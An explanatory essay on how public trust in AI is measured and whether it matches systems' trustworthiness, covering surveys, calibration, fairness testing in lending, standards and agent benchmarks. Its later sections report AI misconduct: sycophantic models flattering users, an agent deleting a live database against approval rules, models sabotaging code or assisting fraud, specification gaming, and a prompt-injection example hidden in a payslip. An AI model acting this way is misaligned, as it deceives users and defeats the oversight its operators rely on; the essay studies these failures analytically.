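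Other polls published under the heading of trust measure something other than trust in AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) mainly measures trust in brands. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), whose theme is trust, includes a poll of 1,090 American adults about how often they use AI in everyday life. The share who never use it fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November, though some of the new users may simply have found AI built into products they already had.

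Trust in AI varies widely between countries. Everett and colleagues report a review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries that measured average trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Spain had the lowest score, 47, and Malaysia the highest, 80. The reviewers attribute such differences to cultural values and experience with technology. Other global studies have found more trust in emerging economies, perhaps because people there have more faith in their governments to regulate AI.

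Some of the gap may come from how people answer questionnaires. Someone who grew up where it is polite to agree may report more trust in a chatbot than someone who grew up where people avoid strong statements, even if they trust it equally. Researchers call such habits response styles. In the Ipsos survey, Japan had consistently low rates of agreement with statements about understanding, impact, trust, excitement and nervousness. Japanese respondents may be both less excited and less nervous than others, or they may be less inclined to agree with any statement. A separate survey in 2026 asked how excited people were about using AI for companionship, and 18 per cent of those in Japan answered "don't know", nearly double the global average.

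Comparisons within a country avoid much of this problem. If the same people rate medical AI above hiring software, their response style probably affects both ratings, so the order is still informative. Researchers can also test for *measurement invariance*, which means that a scale works the same way in different groups, so that equal scores reflect equal trust.

Translation can undermine such comparisons too. Benk and colleagues point out that the German version of the scale by Jian and colleagues comes with advice to score trust and distrust separately, while the English original treats them as opposites. German and English trust scores may therefore be based on different statements. Equal scores can also have different causes. In one experiment, Americans and Indians trusted algorithms about equally overall, but the Americans trusted them less if they felt that algorithms overlook what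 is distinctive about a person, while familiarity with the algorithm mattered more for the Indians.

Samples also differ. The respondents in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, and Stanford HAI warns that this may exaggerate how much contact the wider workforce has with AI. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, which is reassuring about the people who answered, but an online survey still excludes anyone who is offline.

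None of these surveys can establish whether AI deserves trust, even with perfect sampling and translation, because they measure respondents' attitudes rather than the software's behaviour. Most of the 55 per cent who trust AI not to discriminate have seen only how it treats them, but discrimination is detected by comparing how it treats different groups.

Surveys can still add to the evidence if they ask people what has happened to them. If thousands of users report that a chatbot gave them the wrong dose of a medicine, investigators know what to test. This works best for failures that users can notice. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly may never learn that the rejection was unfair, so she couldn't report it in a survey.

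## Whether people's trust matches what systems deserve

Making an AI system more trustworthy does not by itself change what people think of it. Suppose a company improves its medical chatbot so that it answers 95 out of 100 questions about drug doses correctly instead of 80. Users who can't tell a right dose from a wrong one won't notice the improvement.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about mismatches between trust and trustworthiness to the 1980s. Early studies of computer-based decision aids found that people followed the advice even when it was clearly wrong, while excessive distrust of control systems contributed to some accidents. Researchers therefore began to aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible.

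### Warranted and calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether a user's trust would change if someone changed how well the system can do what it is supposed to do. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted.

The table shows three invented users of the medical chatbot. Each estimates how many dose questions out of 100 the chatbot answers correctly, before and after an update that makes it worse.

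| User | What her or his trust rests on | Estimate when 80 are right | Estimate when 50 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | The answers are well written | 80 | 80 |
| Karim | He checks a sample with a pharmacist | 80 | 50 |
| Ines | She checks a sample herself and misses some mistakes | 90 | 60 |

Before the update, Nora's trust was calibrated only because the chatbot happened to be as good as she judged it to be from its prose. Karim's trust is both calibrated and warranted. Ines's trust is warranted, because it falls when the chatbot gets worse, but it is always ten points too high.

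Jacovi and Miller point out that people's trust in a trustworthy system can be unwarranted even if the system never fails them. But Nora will keep following the chatbot's advice after the update, when half of it is wrong.

Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. The lung specialist did much the same when she accepted an AI system's readings because she liked the look of the screen. A large budget tends to pay for both a good interface and a good model, so the interface is some evidence of the model's quality. The specialist was relying on a real correlation, so it may seem harsh to call her trust unwarranted. But a company that knows what impresses users can pay for the polish alone, and if enough companies do so, the correlation disappears.

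The definition requires trust to change without specifying the direction, so a user who trusted a chatbot more after it got worse would meet it. It is also too easy to meet in extreme cases, since even Nora would presumably lose faith in a chatbot that answered in gibberish. Jacovi and Miller partly deal with this by making warrant a matter of degree. They suggest that experimenters measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change then indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Experimenters should also record the direction of the change and alter the model by realistic amounts.

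### Judging a system by its cues

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so users have to infer it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, a paper from 2025, describe how they do this in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. They borrow from the psychology of how people judge one another. Extraversion is also invisible, but someone who meets a talkative man in colourful clothes will probably infer it. His clothes and his talk are *cues*. A user's judgement of a system is accurate to the extent that four conditions hold:

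- *Relevance*: the cue really does go together with trustworthiness.
- *Availability*: the user has access to the cue.
- *Detection*: she notices it.
- *Utilisation*: she interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

Suppose Leila asks a medical chatbot how much ibuprofen to give her son. She could judge whether to trust its answer by its fluent, confident tone or by its test record. The developer had doctors check its answers to 1,000 questions about children's doses, and they found 970 correct.

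| Condition | Fluent tone | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Low, because a language model can be equally fluent when it is wrong | High, because the test covered questions like hers |
| Availability | It is present in every answer | It is on the developer's website |
| Detection | She can hardly miss it | She has to find a small link at the bottom of the page |
| Utilisation | She takes it for expertise | She may not see that the test covered only otherwise healthy children |

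The tone has every advantage over the test record except relevance. The developer could make the record easier to detect by moving it to the top of the screen, but Leila would still have to realise that it means little if her son has kidney disease. She might also give it too little weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than information from large-scale testing. If the chatbot was right about Leila's migraine last week, that may impress her more than the 970 correct answers.

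Information about a system's performance can change people's beliefs without changing their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

In the model, a system's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which it meets the user's own standards, so it depends partly on the user. A diagnostic system with 85 per cent accuracy may be trustworthy for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do better. Trustworthiness can also differ between two people with the same standard. If a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both want a skin-cancer system to be right 90 per cent of the time, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin meets the standard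 only for the light-skinned user.

This handles the skin-cancer case well, but it has the awkward consequence that a system becomes more trustworthy when its users lower their standards. Schlicker and colleagues accept this, with people who unrealistically expect machines to be perfect in mind. But a company could also persuade patients to expect very little, and on this account its chatbot would become more trustworthy without any change to the software. A public requirement therefore needs a standard that does not change with users' expectations.

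Most people never test a system themselves and depend on what others have concluded about it. Schlicker and colleagues call these conclusions *secondary cues*, which include manuals, certificates and a coworker's recommendation. Such cues save effort, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. They can also be incomplete, for example if a designer reports a system's overall accuracy but not how many illnesses it misses, or false, like the fraudulent data Volkswagen supplied about its cars' emissions.

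Trust based on a secondary cue can still be warranted. If inspectors would withdraw a chatbot's certificate when its answers got worse, and Leila would then stop using the chatbot, her trust depends on its quality even though she has never tested it. If the certificate would stay on the website regardless of quality, it gives her no better reason to trust the chatbot than its fluent tone does.

### How people judge medical advice

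The model is theoretical, but an experiment on medical advice supports the worry about Leila. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, an early language model, to answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health platform. Four physicians judged the accuracy of these answers. In one experiment, 96 people then rated a mixture of doctors' and AI answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

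| Answer | Easy to understand | Trustworthy | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a doctor | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| By AI, high accuracy | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| By AI, low accuracy | 4.48 | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They also found the AI answers easier to understand, whether or not the physicians considered them accurate. They may therefore have based their trust on clarity, although the experiment did not test this.

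The "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of them were plainly wrong. The participants were also only imagining that they were the patients, and current models make far fewer medical mistakes than GPT-3 did. But if readers still judge answers by how clear they are, their trust in better models will be calibrated but not warranted, as Nora's was before the update.

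People may also trust medical advice too little because of where it comes from. The German science news service idw reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even if they thought a doctor had used the AI as an aid. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 100 people saw answers with randomly assigned source labels and trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor. The text was the same, so its quality cannot explain the difference in trust.

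In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues studied people's reasons in more detail through 51 interviews with 65 participants about a virtual doctor based on a language model. Trust ranged from none to complete, and many participants trusted it only on certain conditions. Participants compared the virtual doctor with different things, held different theories about how it worked and looked for different cues. They also cared whether third parties had been involved in developing and testing it. Interviews can show which cues people look for, but not whose trust was accurate. Someone who trusted the virtual doctor completely may have had lower standards than the others, or may have been wrong about it.

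### Labels and human-like descriptions

The word "trustworthy" is a secondary cue when a company or regulator attaches it to a product. In their experiment on AI in cars, Dorsch and Deroy compared it with "reliable" and expected the "trustworthy" label to make people hold the AI less accountable and blame it less. But the average ratings hardly differed on a five-point scale (3.47 against 3.53 for accountability, and 3.50 against 3.52 for blame). The label also had no significant effect on how competent the technology seemed to people or whether they intended to use it.

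People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed significantly more with only two of eight statements about the technology: that it cares about our well-being (p = 0.003) and that it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048). The second result is weak, because eight independent comparisons have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one result like it even if the label has no effect. The first is stronger statistically, but the text for that group had mentioned that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. These results give little support to the hope that calling AI trustworthy will lead more people to use it, though a certificate backed by known tests might have a larger effect than the word alone.

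Critics of AI marketing often fear that human-like language makes people trust products too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this on 954 people with eight pairs of invented products. In each pair, they randomly assigned one product a human-like description and the other a plain one. An assistant called Cameron, for example, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. When participants chose which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the plain one 2,441 times. The split was not significantly different from half.

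The results varied by product. Human-like descriptions helped personal assistants and recommender systems, but in one of the two studies people preferred plain descriptions of drones. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils, so a choice did not always indicate trust. A few thought that the plainly described product contained no AI, and one of them wrote, "I prefer this to AI". Plain wording can therefore mislead people too, even when it is technically more accurate.

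Making a product behave like a person, rather than just describing it in human terms, can increase people's trust in what it says. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports that people trusted the accuracy of a language model's information more when it came with a computer-generated voice. In some contexts, they also rated the information as more accurate when the model used the word "I". Neither the voice nor the pronoun is evidence that the information is true, so the extra trust was unwarranted.

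But human-like design does not increase trust everywhere. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name, emoji, an informal style and varying response times. Others were warm and asked friendly follow-up questions, and others had both sets of features or neither. On a five-point scale, people who used the version with all these features rated it about 0.39 points more human-like than people who used the version with none, but not more competent or intelligent.

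Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and a trust game, and found that human-like design did not generally increase it. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. The comparisons between countries were exploratory, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect in any one country, but they are evidence against a simple rule that people trust whatever seems human. Schlicker and colleagues describe human-likeness as a cue that may be unrelated to trustworthiness but that people often weigh heavily. How heavily they weigh it seems to depend on the product, the feature and the culture.

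### Explanations

Explanations should be a better cue to trustworthiness than a friendly voice, and nearly every list of requirements for trustworthy AI asks for them in some form. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether making a system interpretable increases trust in it. Jacovi and Miller argue that explanations should increase people's trust in a system if it is trustworthy and their distrust if it is not.

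People's trust in AI systems often doesn't match what the systems deserve. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when it added supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

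In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, by contrast, highlighting the influential words helped people to accept good advice without accepting more bad advice. That experiment used a different kind of explanation. The highlights showed which words had affected the verdict, so the reader could look at them and disagree. A language model can produce supporting details for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so the details are poor evidence that the answer is right. A source gives the reader something outside the model to check, and an inconsistency is a sign that something has gone wrong. A regulator who requires "an explanation" without specifying the kind may therefore increase reliance on mistakes.

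### Flattering answers

People may also trust a system more because of behaviour that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models did this even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

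Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments on the effects of such flattery. In one, 804 people imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of their actions. The table shows how people who received approving responses differed from those who received disapproving ones.

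| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Trust in the AI's performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had flattered them or not. Some described the flattering one as "fair" or "honest".

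The experiment with real conflicts is harder to interpret than it looks, because its comparison chatbot disapproved of whatever the user had done instead of weighing both sides. Some users may have been in the right, and so had good reason to trust that chatbot less. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, at least if the online community judged them correctly, and in those disputes people trusted the worse advice more.

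The increases in trust were small, but they could have large effects if developers train models on users' ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, training will produce more flattery, and people will trust the model more as its advice gets worse. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. A company that measured progress by users' trust would count this as a success.

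### Relying on an assistant that is always wrong

Recent experiments come closest to the causal test. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an AI assistant's accuracy and measured how much people relied on it. Participants first answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, by choosing between two options. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the assistant had by then.

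Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Among participants who did not get this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive for this group.

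People's reliance on the assistant was at least partly warranted only when they received feedback, because only then did it depend on how good the assistant was. Without feedback, reliance was unwarranted even though people could question the assistant and examine its arguments. Participants tended to rely on the assistant heavily from the start and relied on it less only when they saw that it was wrong. Across the conversations, flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with success.

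The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people got only 47 per cent of them right, slightly fewer than they could expect from tossing a coin. An accountant who asks a chatbot about bookkeeping would catch many more of its mistakes than these participants did. But people often seek advice because they don't know the answer, and Leila is in much the same position as the participants.

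### What this means for policy

In the experiments, people who got no feedback followed an assistant that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right. The European guidelines, as Everett and colleagues quote them, call trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI. The experiments contradict this claim if it means that people won't use untrustworthy systems.

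Policymakers may instead mean that people will come to trust systems that meet the requirements. Whether they do depends on what users can find out. Everett and colleagues argue that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot make people trust it, because people form their own impressions. The researchers still expect good systems to gain more trust on the whole. Experiments by Jones and colleagues support this expectation where users learn how the advice turned out. Where users do not learn this, a company can meet every requirement without gaining their trust, while a competitor can gain it through flattery.

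A government that wants the requirements to affect trust therefore has to ask what users would notice if a system failed to meet each one. Drivers will find out if a navigation app is inaccurate, but an applicant refused by a bank cannot tell from her own case whether its scoring software is unfair. Making the software fairer will not affect her trust unless someone she has reason to believe tells her about it in a way she can understand.

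Average trust is also the wrong measure of success. Suppose people's trust is 60 out of 100 both in systems that meet the requirements and in those that do not. A publicity campaign that raised both figures to 70 would increase the use of AI, but it would expose more people to bad systems. It would be better if trust in the good systems stayed at 60 and trust in the bad ones fell to 30, even though the average would be lower.

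### Do laboratory results apply to long-term use?

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments and may reveal little about people who use the same system for years. Research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, has a similar limitation. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) observes that most studies use predefined tasks or controlled settings, so researchers still poorly understand how trust develops in everyday use. Jacovi and Miller go further, arguing that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task doesn't measure trust at all, because nothing is at stake.

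The objection is strong against some of the experiments. Inie and colleagues' participants chose between pairs of imaginary products, so they had nothing to lose. Someone who used one of these products for a month would soon forget how the advertisement had described it. First impressions probably matter less as people gain experience.

Experience does not reliably make trust more accurate. Schlicker and colleagues expect that daily use could make people better at noticing and using cues, or worse, if habit makes them less attentive. The few studies that follow trust over time are inconclusive. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's trust in a system fell over 15 cases, but the order of the cases no longer explained the change once the analysis accounted for the experimental conditions. A fall in trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before, and the researchers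 could not establish whether trust had moved closer to what the system deserved.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. By the third, about 70 per cent said that using AI for professional problem-solving was not cheating, and the same share said that using it in academic assessments was. But their trust in what AI can do may have drifted towards over-reliance on it for complex technical tasks. This evidence is weak because it is self-reported, but it does not support the idea that time alone corrects trust.

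Whether people get feedback matters more than how long they use a system. A driver learns within the hour whether her navigation app chose a bad route. A man who asks a chatbot whether a mole is harmless may not learn for years that it was wrong, and someone who relies on its view of a quarrel with her sister may never find out. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks like navigation. For the others, long use is rather like a longer run of the no-feedback version of Jones and colleagues' experiment.

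Researchers could test this outside the laboratory, because companies often replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name and appearance. With users' consent, researchers could record how often people check and follow a chatbot's advice for several months before and after such a change, and measure the accuracy of both versions. If people kept following the advice just as often after the error rate had doubled, months of using the chatbot would not have made their trust warranted.

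## How a system's trustworthiness is tested

Refused applicants cannot judge whether a bank's scoring software is fair, so somebody else has to test it. The word "fairness" on a requirements list gives the tester little guidance. She needs to know what counts as unfair, how to measure it and how much is too much, and she will not find the answers by examining the software.

### From a principle to a verdict

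Suppose the bank wants to know whether its software is fair to two ethnic groups, A and B. The table shows the steps from the principle of fairness to a verdict on the software. The last column lists the decisions that the bank cannot settle by measurement.

| Step | What the bank writes down | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The software should be fair | Which groups matter: ethnic groups, women, the old, the self-employed? |
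| Definition | People who would repay have an equal chance of a loan in either group | Is it unfair to refuse good payers, or to lend less to one group? |
| Metric | The share of good payers whom the software refuses, in each group | Do loans to people who then default count as mistakes too? |
| Threshold | The two shares differ by at most two percentage points | How much inequality is tolerable? |
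| Verdict | The software passes | Who gets the benefit of the doubt if the result is uncertain? |

The choice of definition can reverse the test's result. In the invented figures below, the software approves, in every group, 90 per cent of people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
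| Would repay and get a loan | 720 | 450 |
| Would default and get a loan | 40 | 100 |
| All loans | 760 (76%) | 550 (55%) |
| Share of loans that people repay | 95% | 82% |

The software is perfectly fair by the bank's metric, because it refuses one good payer in ten in both groups. A tester who compared approval rates would find that group B's was 21 percentage points lower. Another who compared repayment rates among borrowers would find that group B's was 13 points lower, and might conclude that the software was too generous to group B.

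More accurate software would not necessarily remove the conflict. For either group,

approval rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

share of loans repaid = p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

where *p* is the share of the group that would repay, *t* is the share of those people who get a loan, and *f* is the share of would-be defaulters who get one. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the approval rates must differ unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the software cannot tell good payers from bad. The shares of loans repaid must differ too, unless *f* is zero. Even perfect software, which lent to everyone who would repay and to nobody else, would approve 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B.

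The bank could equalize the approval rates by making 210 more loans in group B. Only 50 people in that group who would repay still lack a loan, so at least 160 of the new loans would go to people who would default. Someone who thinks fairness means treating people according to whether they will repay will reject this. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because employers have long underpaid its members may look at the same figures and reply that equal error rates pass the injustice on.

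The bank's metric is also hard to measure. A bank learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so it cannot observe how many good payers it has refused. It could lend to a random sample of the applicants the software would turn down, and accept the losses. Otherwise, it has to estimate the figure from borrowers who resemble those applicants.

Suppose a test on 800 good payers in group A and 500 in group B finds that the software refuses 10 per cent of those in group A and 12 per cent of those in group B. Even if the software treated the groups alike, a gap of up to about three and a half points could easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't settle whether the software is fair. The bank will want to presume that it is fair until someone proves otherwise, and a refused applicant will want the opposite presumption.

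### The gap between functions and norms

Lawyers tend to work at the top of the first table and engineers in the middle. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, describe the result as a gap between functional trustworthy AI, which concerns how to build technically reliable and safe systems, and normative trustworthy AI, which concerns the laws and standards those systems must satisfy. Developers found the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, hard to comply with, partly because they could not relate its requirements to technical choices. Di Scala and colleagues expect the same trouble with the EU's AI Act, which also comes without techniques for developers to use.

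One proposal is a shared vocabulary for describing a system's components. A developer would choose each component's function, such as ranking items or summarising text, from a fixed list and add where its data comes from and which other components it depends on. Standard relations would then show whether the component supports a trustworthiness requirement, harms it or possibly affects it. In the proposal's example, a recommender system supports technical robustness by behaving consistently, but it may harm fairness by relying too much on items that are already popular.

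A description of the bank's software might record that the scoring component uses postcodes, and that postcodes possibly affect fairness because they can reveal ethnic origin. A developer who had never read the AI Act would then know to check the use of postcodes for unfairness, but not whether to compare error rates or approval rates. Di Scala and colleagues present the vocabulary as an initial design and warn that it should not serve as a stamp of approval or a guarantee of correctness. They also point out that norms may change in response to technical limits, and technology in response to norms, so any mapping between them will need constant revision.

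Villamizar and colleagues pay more attention to who makes the decisions. In their example, a team building a hiring platform brings together personnel staff, data scientists, lawyers and regulators to list their concerns. The team then writes each concern into a document that software engineers already use. For explainability, the system specification requires a plain-language explanation with every decision. The personnel staff define how the platform ranks people, and a legal expert validates the documents. This is a clear improvement on stating a principle alone, because an engineer can check whether each decision has an explanation. The team would still have to test whether applicants find the explanations plain.

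### Checklists, frameworks and standards

Organisations have had other tools for some years, such as the European self-assessment list. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, observe that such tools cover both social and technical matters but seldom quantify anything, and that self-assessment is partly subjective. Software toolkits are more quantitative but narrower. AIF360 measures bias in datasets and models, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox simulates attacks, so each covers only a small part of the list. A bank could use a bias toolkit to calculate all the gaps in the lending example but would still have to choose between them.

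The US framework that NIST published in 2023 gives organisations guidance on managing risks. Its seven characteristics describe a trustworthy system as:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Unlike the European list, it has no separate entry for human oversight or the environment. Its wording on fairness is realistic, since "managed" implies that some bias will remain, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much.

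ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, defined trustworthiness in 2020 as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable manner", as Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues report in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (2024). This definition does not supply the missing numbers, and stakeholders such as the bank's shareholders and its applicants may expect incompatible things. The useful part for a tester is "in a verifiable manner", but Bisconti and colleagues leave those words out of their own definition. They define trustworthiness as something that observers attribute to a system when it meets their expectations. In their example, a robot has to pour water into a glass, and people will doubt that it can do the job if it moves awkwardly. People may well come to trust robots this way, but a tester would measure how much of the water ended up in the glass.

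In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing standards for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that a company which follows them complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Agreement on the basic terms has been slow. In 2024, Bisconti and colleagues found no generally accepted classification of the characteristics that make up trustworthiness. Even "transparency" could mean either telling people what a system is for or letting them see how it works.

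Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, concern how an organisation manages AI, so complying with them does not show that a particular product is fair. Common tests were still scarce in 2026 for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act by themselves. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They found no standardised way to evaluate trust in any of the four fields. They would like a scheme similar to the graded certification that the aviation and car industries use.

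### Scoring a system's parts with PageRank

Papademas and colleagues try to make assessment less subjective with two algorithms that computer scientists developed for the web. PageRank scores a page by the pages that link to it:

PR(p) = (1 − α) / N + α × Σ PR(q) / L(q)

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*. The factor α is usually 0.85. The formula models a person who follows links at random but, 15 per cent of the time, jumps to a random page on the web. A page's score is the probability of finding her there. In TrustRank, she jumps only to pages that people have selected as trustworthy. Trust spreads from those pages through links, so a page that can't be reached from any of them scores zero.

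In the new method, the "pages" are the aspects of a requirement and the components of an AI system, and a link means one relies on another. A component with a high PageRank and a low TrustRank deserves close monitoring, because a lot depends on it but it has little connection to the parts people trust.

Papademas and colleagues applied TrustRank to diagrams of hypothetical systems, one of which concerned technical robustness and safety. The aspect "reliability and reproducibility" scored 0.19 when they selected it and the fallback plan as trusted, but 0 when they selected security, accuracy and two components instead, although the system was the same. They acknowledge that choosing the trusted parts is subjective, and the method also assumes that the links in the diagram are correct. The calculation doesn't use any observations of how the software behaves, so it cannot show that a system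 is trustworthy. It could still help a tester with limited time decide which components to examine first.

### From question sets to agents

Tests of behaviour are a more direct source of evidence. In 2024, TrustLLM scored 16 language models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, using more than 30 datasets. A *benchmark* like this is a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking them. A safety test, for example, can count how often a model refuses harmful requests. TrustLLM's principles also included transparency and accountability, but the benchmark did not score them. A chatbot's answers are unlikely to show whether its maker will compensate the people it harms.

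Question sets suited systems that only answered questions, but agents can do damage directly. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, which held records of more than a thousand users, although its instructions required human approval for any change.

Researchers have therefore turned to tests that give a model tools and a job. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Companies have also broadened their own assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's leading models, has sections on loss of control, testing by outside organisations and *specification gaming*, which means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose.

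Qi and colleagues propose five properties for agents. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with an agent that reads applications, looks up records and writes to applicants:

- *Reliability*: it completes legitimate tasks correctly and does not refuse them. It tells an applicant what her own file contains when she asks.
- *Robustness*: it keeps to its task when its inputs are faulty or hostile. It ignores a line hidden in a payslip that tells it to approve the loan.
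- *Safety*: it stays within its permissions and gets confirmation before risky actions. It does not send customers' files to a stranger who claims to be an auditor.
- *Social-ethical alignment*: it treats people fairly, resists manipulation and protects other people's private information.
- *Operational integrity*: it copes with broken tools and tight budgets, and leaves a record that auditors can follow.

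Thirteen models were each tested on 100 scenarios, with the same instructions and five simulated tools. Every scenario had a severity from 1 to 5. A model's *risk-weighted failure* is the total severity of the scenarios it failed, divided by the total severity of all 100. The table shows how many scenarios two of the models passed.

| Property | Scenarios | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
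| Reliability | 26 | 26 | 23 |
| Robustness | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Safety | 22 | 3 | 8 |
| Social-ethical alignment | 18 | 5 | 9 |
| Operational integrity | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Risk-weighted failure (lower is better) | 100 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The models are nearly equal in the last row, but the Llama model resisted every hostile input and failed almost every safety scenario, while the GPT model was less extreme in both respects. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough. They accept a weighted total when the people who will use the system know their priorities, but the choice of weights can change which model wins. If safety counts for half of the total and the other four properties share the rest equally, the GPT model wins by 0.55 to 0.48. If robustness counts for half instead, the Llama model wins by 0.80 to 0.63.

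A profile of five scores still depends on which properties someone chose to score. Al-Refai and colleagues also use five properties, but theirs are keeping within safety limits, coping with faults and attacks, being open to inspection, leaving a record that shows who was responsible, and protecting data and systems. Leaving out fairness is understandable for a system that balances a power grid, but an assessor who used this list for the bank's agent could overlook the property that applicants care about most.

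Qi and colleagues also showed that the scores depend on the whole system, not only the model. They added two safeguards: one marked everything a tool returned as untrusted, and the other blocked risky actions, as a human supervisor might. All 13 systems improved. GPT-oss-120B's score fell from 0.48 to a perfect 0, while Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.46 to 0.44, because most of its failures came from obeying improper requests by the user.

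A perfect score on 100 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, an agent that fails in nearly 3 per cent of such situations would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 100. At that failure rate, an agent handling 1,000 applications a day could make almost 30 serious mistakes.

### Whether benchmarks measure trustworthiness

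The scenarios were not a random sample of real situations, and few benchmarks use one. This bears on their construct validity. A benchmark may measure resistance to hostile inputs well and still measure trustworthiness poorly.

Qi and colleagues rated seven well-known benchmarks on how well they covered eight aspects of an agent's work. Each was strong in one or a few areas, such as completing tasks or resisting attacks. None tested the social setting in which an agent works, and none made operational limits or the severity of failures a main focus. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, so others might dispute some of them, but the overall pattern is plausible because code is much easier to grade than a conversation with a desperate applicant.

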